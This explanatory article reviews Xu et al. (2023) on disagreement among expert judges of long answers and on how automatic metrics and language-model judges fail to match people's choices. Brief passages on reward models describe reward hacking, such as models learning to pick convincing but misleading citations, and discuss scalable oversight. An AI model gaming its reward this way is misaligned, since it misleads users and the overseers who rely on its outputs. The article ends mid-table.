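# Xu et al. (2023) on Expert Disagreement and Automatic Metrics in Long-Form Question Answering

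## How long answers were judged before 2023

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) reported that people trained in a subject often disagree about which of two paragraph-length answers to an open question is better. They also tested twelve automatic metrics, programs that score answers or pick the better of two without a human, and none reliably matched people's choices.

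The findings matter beyond evaluation because developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so a weakness in those choices can end up in the models. Xu and colleagues built on two evaluations from 2021, both of which used questions from the same Reddit forum.

### Questions from "Explain Like I'm Five"

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with an explanation of a paragraph or more. In most earlier question-answering datasets, the answers were names or short phrases, which a program can check by comparing strings. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset of long answers, also named ELI5. It has 272,000 questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow and other users vote on the replies. The answers average 130 words,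 compared with 2 in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Most of the questions are "why" or "how" questions, such as how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems.

A question about how jellyfish function has many acceptable answers. One reply might describe the ring of nerve cells around the animal's bell, and another how little a jellyfish has to work out in a life that can last only hours. Both can be right while sharing few words. Fan and colleagues used the reply with the most votes as the reference answer, the human-written answer that a metric compares with the one it is scoring. But 63% of the questions had at least one other reply that passed their threshold of two more upvotes than downvotes. Reddit users can also read the existing replies before they write and may want to add a different perspective, so good answers to the same question can differ even more than they would if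 written independently.

The dataset was still in use in 2025, when *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* used 10,444 of its questions to train models on open-ended answers.

### ROUGE and the *Hurdles* evaluation

Fan and colleagues knew that their questions allowed diverse answers, but they scored systems with ROUGE because they found it useful for ranking related models. ROUGE, originally designed to score summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a machine-written text shares with a human-written reference.

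Counting shared words and two-word sequences can give a correct sentence and its reverse the same score, as an example from the slides with which Lin (2004) presented ROUGE shows. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three single words with the reference and one two-word sequence, "the gunman". A variant called ROUGE-L distinguishes the candidates by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series has three words for the correct sentence and two for the reversed one.

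Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that comparing word order, though enough to score a four-word sentence correctly, is not enough for a long answer to an open question. They built a system that reached the top of the public ELI5 leaderboard, then examined that result critically. As part of this work, they used ROUGE-L to score texts that nobody would accept as answers. Mohit Iyyer also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

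| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data, to some other question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier system that retrieves documents | 16.1 |
| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |

On the automatic metric, copies of the question scored higher than a real system's answers, and a new system by Krishna and colleagues scored higher than the human answers. But in 203 ratings, people chose the human answer 68% of the time and the new system's answer 14% of the time; the rest were ties. This gap is wide enough that a larger sample isn't needed. Answer length explains some of the metric's failure. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to the first tenth, the score fell from 24.4 to 17.4, and it rose steadily as they restored the text.

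Their other control experiment also casts doubt on the leaderboard. The system was supposed to base its answers on Wikipedia passages it retrieved, so they replaced those passages with random ones. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human judges had a slight preference for the answers written with the retrieved passages, choosing them 40% of the time and the answers written with random ones 33%.

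Krishna and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, to compare pairs of answers shown in random order. The volunteers chose which answered the question better and, if they had time, which was more coherent and which was more factually correct. They could declare a tie and use a search engine, though they were advised to stay on Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair. In interviews afterwards, they said that correctness was hard to assess because the topics were often unfamiliar, and that long answers were tiring to compare, especially when one part was right and the rest contradicted it. They also said that subject experts would judge factual correctness better, and Xu and colleagues later hired such experts.

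### WebGPT: non-experts with documents

OpenAI tried to make judging easier without experts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages as references, and write an answer that cites them. They collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, 98% of them on ELI5 questions. The judges were 56 contractors, who usually had at least an undergraduate degree but no particular expertise in the question. Five of them supplied about half of the data.

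A comparison took about ten minutes. The full procedure asked the contractor to rate how trustworthy each answer's references were, mark how well they supported each claim, compare the answers on points such as coherence, and finally judge overall usefulness, taking all of this into account. Usually only the final judgment was required. Contractors judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge, but did not have to check whether it was true.

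Judging whether references support a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, is a sensible compromise because people can agree on it more easily. But Xu and colleagues point out that a source may be wrong or out of date, so an answer can be faithful to its references and still incorrect. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own method rewards a model for picking references that judges will find convincing, even where these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also did not test their hypothesis that WebGPT invents fewer facts than GPT-3, because their contractors had trouble spotting subtle inventions.

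The contractors preferred answers from the system's best version to answers written by people using the same browsing tool 56% of the time. Other contractors, who had much shorter instructions and no references to look at, preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

### From choices to a training signal

WebGPT's comparisons served both to grade the system and to train a reward model, whose scores developers use to improve another model. This method has become standard.

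To give a pairwise preference, a person reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. Nakano and colleagues used only the final preference for training, leaving out the notes on individual claims and merging "much better" with "better".

The reward model reads the question and a single answer, with its references, and puts out a number, the score *s*. The scores have a meaning only in relation to each other. The gap between two of them stands for the probability that a person will prefer the first answer:

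P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

At first the scores predict people's choices poorly. Training adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If answer A leads by one point and the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as the model allows.

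Nakano and colleagues used the finished reward model in place of human judges in two ways. In the simpler one, the system writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the other, reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards that train the system to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Human judges preferred the picked answers to those of the unimproved system 68% of the time, and preferred the answers produced after reinforcement learning 58% of the time.

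Suppose ten judges compare the same two answers, and five choose the thorough one while five choose the short one. The penalty is lowest when both answers have the same score. The same would be true if all ten had called the answers equally good, because Nakano and colleagues entered a tie as a 50% preference for each side. The scores therefore don't show whether the judges disagreed or all saw a tie. In practice, the WebGPT data generally contain only one verdict per pair, so the method has even less information, and the label depends on which contractor happened to get the task.

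In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of this training method, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the method's usual formal model. The model assumes one human with one consistent set of desires, plus random noise. Differences between judges therefore count as noise, and the majority preference wins. Disagreement is common. In three projects the survey cites, judges agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time.

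Random errors in judges' comparisons average out as the data grow, so the main problem they pose is the expense of collecting more. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of WebGPT's reward model by only about 1.8%. Errors that judges share are worse, because more data reinforce them. If contractors lean towards confident prose or impressive citations, the model's scores will too, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers will favour those traits. Casper and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which strong optimisation for an imperfect measure of a goal tends to produce poor results on the goal itself.

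### Scalable oversight

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. To study it before such systems existed, they adopted an earlier proposal called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model, and experts grade the result only at the end. The first trial used an answer key instead of experts and counted only four participants on each of two tasks. People who could question an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Casper and colleagues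 were less hopeful about human feedback by itself. They listed people's poor evaluation of difficult tasks among its fundamental limits, and cited an experiment in which judges with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Sandwiching depends on experts being able to give a definitive verdict, so expert disagreement is a problem for it when there is no answer key. This connection is an inference, since Xu and colleagues present their work as research on evaluation and do not discuss oversight.

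### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how much judges agree is pairwise agreement, the share of cases in which two judges of the same item give the same verdict. Nakano and colleagues found 73% among their contractors, counting half an agreement when one contractor called a tie and the other made a clear choice. With three judges, each of the three possible pairs is compared, so if two judges choose A and the third chooses B, one pair in three agrees.

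Such percentages look better than they are, because people who guess also agree some of the time. The guide *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* illustrates this with two observers who each toss a fair coin: they will match in half of all cases. Kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the WebGPT contractors' 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. This conversion is rough because of the ties.

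Fleiss' kappa, the version used in the 2023 paper, also works for more than two judges. It estimates chance agreement from the judges' verdicts, so it is sensitive to lopsided choices. If judges pick the machine's answer 90% of the time overall, two of them would agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44, whereas it would give 0.80 if the choices had split evenly.

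Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The scale labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch based these boundaries on personal opinion and offered no evidence for them.

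## Thirteen experts compare 140 pairs of answers

Xu and colleagues used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to find judges who could tell whether an answer was correct. They wanted three people for each of seven domains, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and work experience in it, for instance as a teacher. Thirty-five candidates each judged five pairs of answers in a paid trial. Only 13 met the requirements and were willing to continue: three each in biology and history, two each in physics and economics, and one each in chemistry, law and computing.

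Each expert judged all 20 questions in their domain, for a total of 260 judgments of 140 pairs. They chose the better answer, with no option for a tie, marked whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph explaining it. Experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, compared with about ten for a WebGPT comparison. At $3.25 a question, they earned between $6.50 and $13 an hour, and the 260 judgments cost $845 in total.

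In 75 of the pairs, one answer came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and the other was a highly upvoted answer from Reddit. The other 65 pairs compared a highly upvoted human answer with one that had fewer votes, to see whether low-effort human answers had the same faults as the model's. Xu and colleagues took the questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" and "AskHistorians", and used only posts from the second half of 2021. The model's training data ended in June 2021, so it could not have memorised the replies. It was told only to write a long answer, with examples and references when necessary. The form labelled the answers A and B without naming their source, though experts could easily recognise a Reddit answer whose writer mentions his own clotting disorder.

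### Which answers the experts chose

Xu and colleagues report their results as percentages. The counts below follow from the number of questions and experts in each domain.

| Domain | Experts | Chose GPT-3 over a human answer | Chose the higher-voted of two human answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.50 |
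| Chemistry | 1 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | – |
| Economics | 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | – |
| Computing | 1 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | – |
| History | 3 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues were surprised that the experts slightly preferred the model's answers, choosing them 61.8% of the time. But this figure is the unweighted average of the seven domain percentages, so ten judgments from one law expert count as much as 45 from three history experts. Pooling the judgments gives 78 of 145, or 54%, and weighting each question equally gives 59%. With 145 judgments, chance could easily shift the pooled figure by eight points, so the data don't establish an overall preference for either kind of answer.

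The experts chose the model's answer in 67 of 100 judgments outside history, but the model did badly in history. Xu and colleagues think this is because the questions and human answers there were the longest and most complex. Human answers in history averaged 158 words, and the model's averaged 85. Length may also have helped the model elsewhere. In economics and law, where experts preferred the model's answer nine times in ten, its median answer lengths were about 105 and 112 words, compared with 66 and 73 for the human answers. But the law result comes from one person's judgments on ten questions, so the domain figures are weak evidence for any explanation.

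Votes only weakly predicted which human answer the experts preferred. Across all domains, the experts chose the higher-voted answer in 74 of 115 judgments (64%). The physics experts split evenly, and the computing expert more often chose the answer with fewer votes. This is another problem with ELI5's use of the top-voted reply as the reference answer.

### How often the experts split

On Landis and Koch's scale, the kappas show fair agreement in economics, moderate agreement in biology and physics, and substantial agreement in history. Xu and colleagues also found that experts agreed more when humans had written both answers. They don't state how many questions the experts disagreed on, but readers can reconstruct the number from their other figures.

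In an appendix, Xu et al. tried GPT-3 as a judge on questions where all of a domain's experts had agreed. They used two of these questions per domain as worked examples in the prompt and tested GPT-3 on the remaining 11 in biology, 13 in physics, 12 in economics and 13 in history. Counting the two examples, the experts were therefore unanimous on 13 of 20 questions in biology, 15 in physics, 14 in economics and 15 in history.

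| Domain | All experts agreed | Experts split | Pairwise agreement | Kappa from this count | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 13 | 7 | 77% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 14 | 6 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| History | 15 | 5 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The reported kappas provide a check on the count. In physics, the two experts agreed on 15 of 20 questions, an observed agreement of 0.75. If they chose A and B about equally often, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which matches the reported value. The same calculation matches exactly in economics and comes within 0.02 of the reported values in biology and history, which had three experts each. Experts who picked one letter slightly more often than the other would produce a gap of that size.

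The test of automatic metrics provides a second check. It needed a single verdict for each pair of answers, which three experts always produce by majority but two produce only if they agree. In the reconstruction, two experts disagreed on 11 pairs, five in physics and six in economics. Subtracting these from 140 leaves 129, the number of expert-judged pairs in that test. The count is still a reconstruction, but anyone can check it against the raw annotations, which Xu, Song and colleagues released in the paper's public repository, *lfqa_eval*.

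Experts disagreed on 23 of the 80 questions that more than one of them judged (29%). If they had picked answers at random, they would have disagreed on about 50. When each expert's verdict is compared with each other expert's on the same question, 35 of the 160 comparisons show disagreement (22%). If developers trained a reward model on one expert's verdict per question, a second expert would therefore disagree with a little more than one label in five. With only 80 questions, the true share that divides experts could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 40%, and the ten experts involved may not be typical of their fields.

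Xu and colleagues report 80% pairwise agreement among the experts. The reconstruction gives 125 of 160, or 78%. The 80% figure may come from biology and history alone, where agreement is exactly 80%, although Xu and colleagues describe it as also covering the domains with two experts.

Both numbers are higher than the 73% agreement that Nakano and colleagues measured among WebGPT's contractors, but this doesn't show that expertise makes people agree more. The contractors mostly compared two answers from versions of the same system, which probably resembled each other more than a Reddit post resembles GPT-3's prose. They could also declare a tie, which the experts could not. Measuring the effect of expertise would require both groups to judge the same pairs under the same rules.

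### Disagreement about facts and about weights

Two experts can prefer different answers because they disagree about facts. One may believe a statement that the other doesn't, or miss an error that the other catches. At least one of them is then mistaken, and evidence can settle the dispute. Experts can also agree on each answer's merits and faults but weigh them differently. For example, one may care most about accuracy and the other about whether a beginner can follow the answer. More evidence won't resolve this kind of disagreement, but stating more clearly who the answer is for might.

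Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to experts weighing the qualities of an answer differently. They emphasise that disagreement doesn't mean one of the experts has failed, and conclude that asking for an overall quality judgment is futile. The experts' comments give this explanation some support, but the published examples don't fit it neatly.

In one pair, someone asks how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. The writer of answer A says it doesn't, because the ear receives "just ONE frequency" at any moment, the sum of all the others. The writer of answer B compares sound to ocean waves that meet and form a new pattern. One physics expert chose A for its accuracy, objecting that ocean waves are transverse (the water moves across the direction of travel) while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves back and forth along it). The other chose B because the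 analogy is easy to picture.

This split is partly a difference in what the experts value, as Xu and colleagues present it, but at least part of it looks like a mistake about physics. The verdict on accuracy is doubtful. Several frequencies add up to one combined vibration that still contains all of them, so answer A is wrong about exactly what was asked. The objection to B is also weak, because water in an ocean wave moves in loops, so the wave isn't purely transverse, and both types of wave add up in the same way. An expert who cared only about accuracy therefore had good reason to choose B.

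The paper's second example is a question about what toll roads are for. The writer of answer A describes a private road near his home, where tolls repay the construction cost and cover repairs and snow removal. The writer of answer B explains more generally that tolls pay for upkeep or other state projects, and that some end once the road is paid off. One economics expert thought A answered the question better, while the other thought a single road was too narrow a case. Both gave completeness as a reason, but they disagreed about what a complete answer would contain. Neither facts nor an agreement on how much completeness should count would settle that disagreement.

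Experts can also prefer the same answer for conflicting reasons. Two biology experts preferred the same explanation of how sperm cells come to carry an X or a Y chromosome. One wrote that both answers had the same information "almost word for word" and chose A for its clearer example. The other found A more comprehensive and B lacking in detail. They can't both be right about the information, but their choices count as agreement. Some of the 57 unanimous questions may involve similar disagreements.

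Ranking the criteria for judges is one way to reduce disagreement about how to weigh them. Nakano and colleagues did this in WebGPT, telling contractors to consider unsupported information first, then whether the answer addressed the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence, and finally irrelevant material. The contractors still disagreed in about a quarter of cases. The ranking was only rough guidance, so this isn't a strict test, but it suggests that judges still have much to disagree about when the criteria are ranked.

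### Would the experts agree with themselves?

Experts can also split because one of them would choose differently on another day. None of the 13 experts judged the same pair twice, so the data can't rule this out. Xu and colleagues asked whether each choice was difficult, but they don't report whether the splits occurred on the difficult pairs.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later ran the missing test in *SciArena*, a platform on which researchers choose between long answers based on scientific literature. They asked a second expert from a closely related field to judge 400 of the pairs, and they also had researchers repeat their judgments after at least two weeks. The researchers agreed with the second expert 82% of the time and with themselves 94% of the time. Two experts with identical opinions who were this inconsistent would also agree about 94% of the time, so inconsistency explains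 roughly a third of the disagreement between experts. The rest reflects stable differences, though these could be about facts as well as about how much weight to give an answer's different qualities.

The gap varied by field. In healthcare, researchers agreed with themselves 91% of the time and with a colleague 87% of the time, so any stable differences between colleagues are likely small. In the humanities and social sciences, the figures were 96% and 78%.

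Other judges are much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten ordinary users compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries. One response in each pair was written with access to personal information about the user, and the other was written without it. When the users repeated the task three days later, they picked the same side in only 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of the cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. They could also call the responses about the same, which gave them an additional way to change their verdict.

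If the 13 experts had changed their minds as often as these users, inconsistency alone could explain all their disagreement. They were probably more consistent, because they spent up to half an hour on a question and had to justify their choice in writing. The researchers on SciArena are therefore a closer comparison, and judging by them, many of the 23 splits probably reflect lasting differences of opinion. To show that no expert was at fault, somebody would have to check the facts in each answer and ask the same experts to judge again.

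### What experts and contractors gave as reasons

To find out what decides a preference, Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 comments from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's contractors, all comparing a model's answer with a human one. They marked which of nine aspects each comment mentioned and which decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factuality in 36 comments and contractors in 20. Completeness, or whether an answer deals with every part of the question, decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors. Contractors more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding decided the choice more often than any other aspect, and equally often in both groups. Xu and colleagues add that no earlier research on long answers had evaluated ease of understanding. This is an overstatement, because Nakano and colleagues gave some of their contractors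 short instructions that defined coherence by which answer was easier to follow.

The two sets of comments are hard to compare because they concern different questions and models. The experts' comments also averaged 174 words and the contractors' 46, so the experts could mention more. Contractors had a separate tool for marking unsupported claims, so they had less reason to repeat those problems in an optional comment.

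The experts' form is a more serious problem. It listed points for them to compare where relevant, including whether each answer covered everything in the question and whether it contained factual errors, which they were to quote and explain. The form therefore prompted experts to discuss the two aspects that supposedly set them apart. It didn't list conciseness or specific detail, which supposedly set contractors apart.

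The form may have had less influence on which aspect decided a choice, but those counts are small, and a difference as large as 12 against 6 in samples of 50 would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The gap in mentions of factuality is too large to attribute to chance, but the form could have produced it.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that experts are better judges of factuality, but a count of mentions can't establish that. Some comments do show knowledge of the subject. One expert correctly faulted an answer for suggesting that blood thinners break down clots. But another, comparing answers about why people go bald on top but not at the sides, preferred the model's answer as more complete because it covered environmental causes as well as hormones. The environmental cause was sunlight, which is not an established explanation for the pattern, and the expert's own comment attributed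 95% of cases to an inherited condition.

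## Automatic metrics tested against human choices

When experts disagree about which of two answers is better, no metric can match all their choices. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how often a metric gave the better score to the answer that a person, or most of a panel, preferred. Because each comparison has two answers, random guessing would match the human preference half the time.

Xu et al. used 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, excluding ties: 129 from their own experts, 2,560 from WebGPT and 789 from the 2021 evaluation by Krishna and colleagues. They also used 854 comparisons of coherence and 469 of factuality, made by some of the judges in the two earlier projects.

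### What the twelve metrics look at

Three of the metrics compare an answer with reference answers that people wrote on Reddit. ROUGE counts shared words, while BERTScore and BLEURT use language models and so can give credit for a paraphrase. If a question had several reference answers, the best match determined the score.

Two metrics use only the answer. Self-BLEU measures how much the answer's sentences repeat each other. GPT-2 perplexity measures how badly the language model GPT-2 predicts each next word in the answer, which is a rough guide to fluency.

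Three more metrics measure how well the answer fits the question. Question likelihood is the probability that T0, a language model, would produce the question given the answer, so off-topic answers score badly. BARTScore is similar but uses a model trained to summarise news. RankGen converts the question and the answer into lists of numbers and calculates how well the lists match.

QAFactEval, originally a test of summaries, compares the answer with evidence documents. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "A ring of nerve cells coordinates the jellyfish's bell." QAFactEval works through it in four steps:

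1. It picks out a noun phrase, such as "a ring of nerve cells".
2. A language model writes a question that the phrase would answer, such as "What coordinates the jellyfish's bell?"
3. A second model looks for the answer in the documents alone. If they don't contain one, that counts against the text.
4. A third model compares the two answers. "The nerve ring" would score well and "the brain" badly.

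The final score combines the results for all the noun phrases. It doesn't measure whether the text is useful.

The last three metrics learned from preferences. Xu and colleagues took 13,065 WebGPT comparisons that weren't ties, used 9,153 for training and kept 1,923 for the test. They trained two versions of Longformer, a small language model that can read long texts, one with the evidence documents and one without. Longformer gives each answer a score *s*. If the person preferred answer 1, the loss that training reduces is:

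L = −log [ e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) ]

This is the same penalty that Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT's reward model, written out in terms of the two scores.

The third learned metric was a version of GPT-3 called curie, with roughly 6 billion parameters. It took both answers as input and produced "Answer1" or "Answer2" rather than a score for each, so its choice could depend on the order of the answers.

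### The results

The table shows the percentage of overall comparisons that each metric got right. The column headings give the number of pairs.

| Metric | Expert pairs (129) | WebGPT, human against model (637) | WebGPT, two models (1,923) | Krishna, human against model (419) | Krishna, two models (370) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always the human answer* | – | 61 | – | 81 | – |
| *Always the longer answer* | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
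| ROUGE | 58 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 61 |
| BLEURT | 62 | 52 | 54 | 42 | 56 |
| Self-BLEU | 36 | 50 | 45 | 57 | 48 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 60 | 48 | 51 | 28 | 52 |
| Question likelihood | 63 | 58 | 51 | 60 | 61 |
| RankGen | 60 | 58 | 52 | 63 | 54 |
| BARTScore | 60 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 55 |
| QAFactEval | – | 50 | 54 | – | – |
| Longformer | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 62 |
| Longformer with documents | – | 60 | 61 | – | – |
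| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 69 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 51 |

For comparison, Xu and colleagues put agreement between people at 80% for their experts and 73% for WebGPT's contractors.

No metric did well on every set of comparisons. On Krishna and colleagues' comparisons of human and model answers, always choosing the human answer was right 81% of the time, while the best metric was right 63% of the time. GPT-2 perplexity was right only 28% of the time, so choosing the answer it scored worse would have beaten every metric in the table. It probably scored the models' answers better because machine-written text is more predictable. Reversing it wouldn't work in general, though, because it was right 60% of the time on the expert pairs.

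Always choosing the longer answer beat all but one of the metrics on the expert pairs, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign that the metrics are brittle. But length is no more dependable. When WebGPT's contractors compared human and model answers for coherence, they preferred the shorter answer 62% of the time.

### How much the results can bear

On the expert pairs, fine-tuned GPT-3 made 89 correct choices and the length rule made 88. With 129 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so the data don't show which is better. ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT were tested on only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare human answer to serve as a reference. ROUGE's 58% accuracy is within the range that guessing could produce.

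The comparison with human agreement is also weaker than it looks. The 80% is an estimate from questions that two or three experts judged, while the metrics were also tested on 60 pairs judged by a single expert and apparently not on the 11 pairs where two experts had split. The human estimate has a margin of error of about eight points, which puts the 11-point gap between GPT-3 and the experts at the edge of what chance could explain.

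A metric could score above 80%, because that figure measures how often one expert matches another, whereas the metrics had to match the majority wherever three experts had voted. A metric that always matched the majority view would score 100%. In biology, two experts agreed 77% of the time, but the reconstructed counts imply that individual experts sided with the majority in 53 of 60 judgments, or 88%. The 88% is inflated because each expert's own vote helps to form the majority.

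The 1,923 WebGPT pairs are better evidence, with a margin of error of only about two points. The best metric matched the human choice in 61% of them, even though it had been trained on thousands of comparisons from the same project. The contractors' 73% isn't strictly comparable, since it includes ties, but chance can't explain a gap of that size. Model size might explain it, since Xu and colleagues decided against fine-tuning a larger version of GPT-3, which would have cost $110 per pass through the data instead of $11. Their result therefore doesn't rule out better metrics than the ones they tested.

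They also concluded that metrics can capture separate aspects of an answer more easily than overall quality. Their best example is QAFactEval, which was right on 69% of WebGPT's 149 factuality comparisons but on only 50% of the overall comparisons between human and model answers. That gap is too large to be chance, and it makes sense because WebGPT's contractors judged factuality by whether the documents supported an answer. QAFactEval's lead over the other metrics is less certain, since Longformer with documents reached 65% on the same pairs. The evidence that metrics can capture coherence is weaker still, because BERTScore was right on 69% of Krishna and colleagues' coherence comparisons between two models but only 39% of those between a human and a model.

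### A language model as judge

In a small pilot, Xu and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, choose between answers. This was an early test of an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to compare answers. The model matched the experts on 40 of 49 pairs (82%), including all 13 in history but only 8 of 13 in physics.

Because the pilot covered only unanimous questions, the pairs were probably easier than average. If the model had done no better than chance on the 23 questions that divided the experts, it would have agreed with a randomly chosen expert on about 73% of questions in those four domains, compared with about 76% for a second expert. With so few pairs, the model's real agreement rate could be much higher or lower, but the pilot gave reason to doubt that automatic evaluation could do no better than the twelve metrics.

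### Larger tests of LLM judges

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models as judges on the 2023 expert data. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the experts' choices 74% of the time, GPT-4o 70%, GPT-5 69% and DeepSeek-V3 66%. The paper doesn't state how many pairs were used, but if the number was close to 129, none of these results is clearly better than choosing the longer answer.

They also criticised the 2023 data because the experts had no reference answers to judge by and couldn't call a tie, and because there were only 260 examples, all in English. The small size is a bigger problem than they said, because the 260 examples are judgments of only 140 pairs. The complaint about references is more debatable, because a reference fixes one view of what a complete answer contains, and experts can disagree about that.

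Fan, Ling and colleagues built their own benchmark of 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions, in English and Chinese. Annotators listed the key points in a reference answer and preferred the response that covered them better. The team deliberately chose responses of similar quality, which makes low scores for the metrics more likely. They tested 17 metrics and later added others, including GPT-5. Averaged over the two languages, GPT-5 matched the annotators' choices 62.5% of the time, o1-mini 60.9%, GPT-4o 57.5% and ROUGE 52.6%.

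The judges almost never called a tie. When the annotators called one, GPT-4o agreed in 9% of the English cases and 15% of the Chinese ones, and no other judge in that analysis did better. Ties explain only part of the shortfall, because GPT-4o still agreed with the annotators only 64% of the time after Fan, Ling and colleagues removed them. Without ties, the annotators chose the longer answer in just 43% of English comparisons. The length rule's success on the 2023 expert pairs therefore doesn't carry over to a test in which people look for specific points.

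*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, February 2026) released 1.3 million comparisons of long answers and tested three language models as judges on a sample. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout were right 68% of the time. A simple linear model did about as well by adding up weighted differences between the two answers on nine features, such as coherence, completeness and grammar. It had the advantage of training on similar comparisons, while the language models had no training for the task. It also relied on a language model for several of the nine scores.

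GPT-4o leaned towards longer answers. In 248 of its 419 errors, it chose the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one, and in the other 171 it did the reverse.

About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a reply counts as the human preference if it has a higher vote score than one posted earlier. The 13 experts in the 2023 study agreed with the votes only 64% of the time, so a judge that agreed perfectly with such experts might match no more than 64% of the vote-based labels. Another 750 comparisons in the sample came from the collection Xu and colleagues had assembled, so the sample doesn't provide a fully independent test of their finding.

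### Judges in mid-2026

In June 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues published a harder test in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The outputs are research reports and surveys averaging about 9,250 tokens (several thousand words), rather than paragraph-length answers. The seven judges were Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Average accuracy was 56% across 32 set-ups, some with aids such as reference answers. The best set-up, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67%. Refusals and inputs too long for a judge to process counted as errors.

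One report of about 12,000 tokens was supposed to explain how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. It covered the software at length but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini reversed its preference in 79% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%.

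Here too, disagreement among people makes the judges' scores hard to interpret. On one of the six datasets, 200 Chinese research reports, agreement among the human experts was 68%. Judges with a list of criteria matched the experts' average scores 71% of the time. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but they suggest that the judges were not clearly worse at this task than another expert would be.

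*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) compared language-model judges with 105 researchers who chose between drafts of literature reviews in their own areas. The main judge was Qwen3-235B, and the second was DeepSeek-V3.2.

| What they compared | Two experts agree | Qwen3-235B agrees with experts | The two LLM judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
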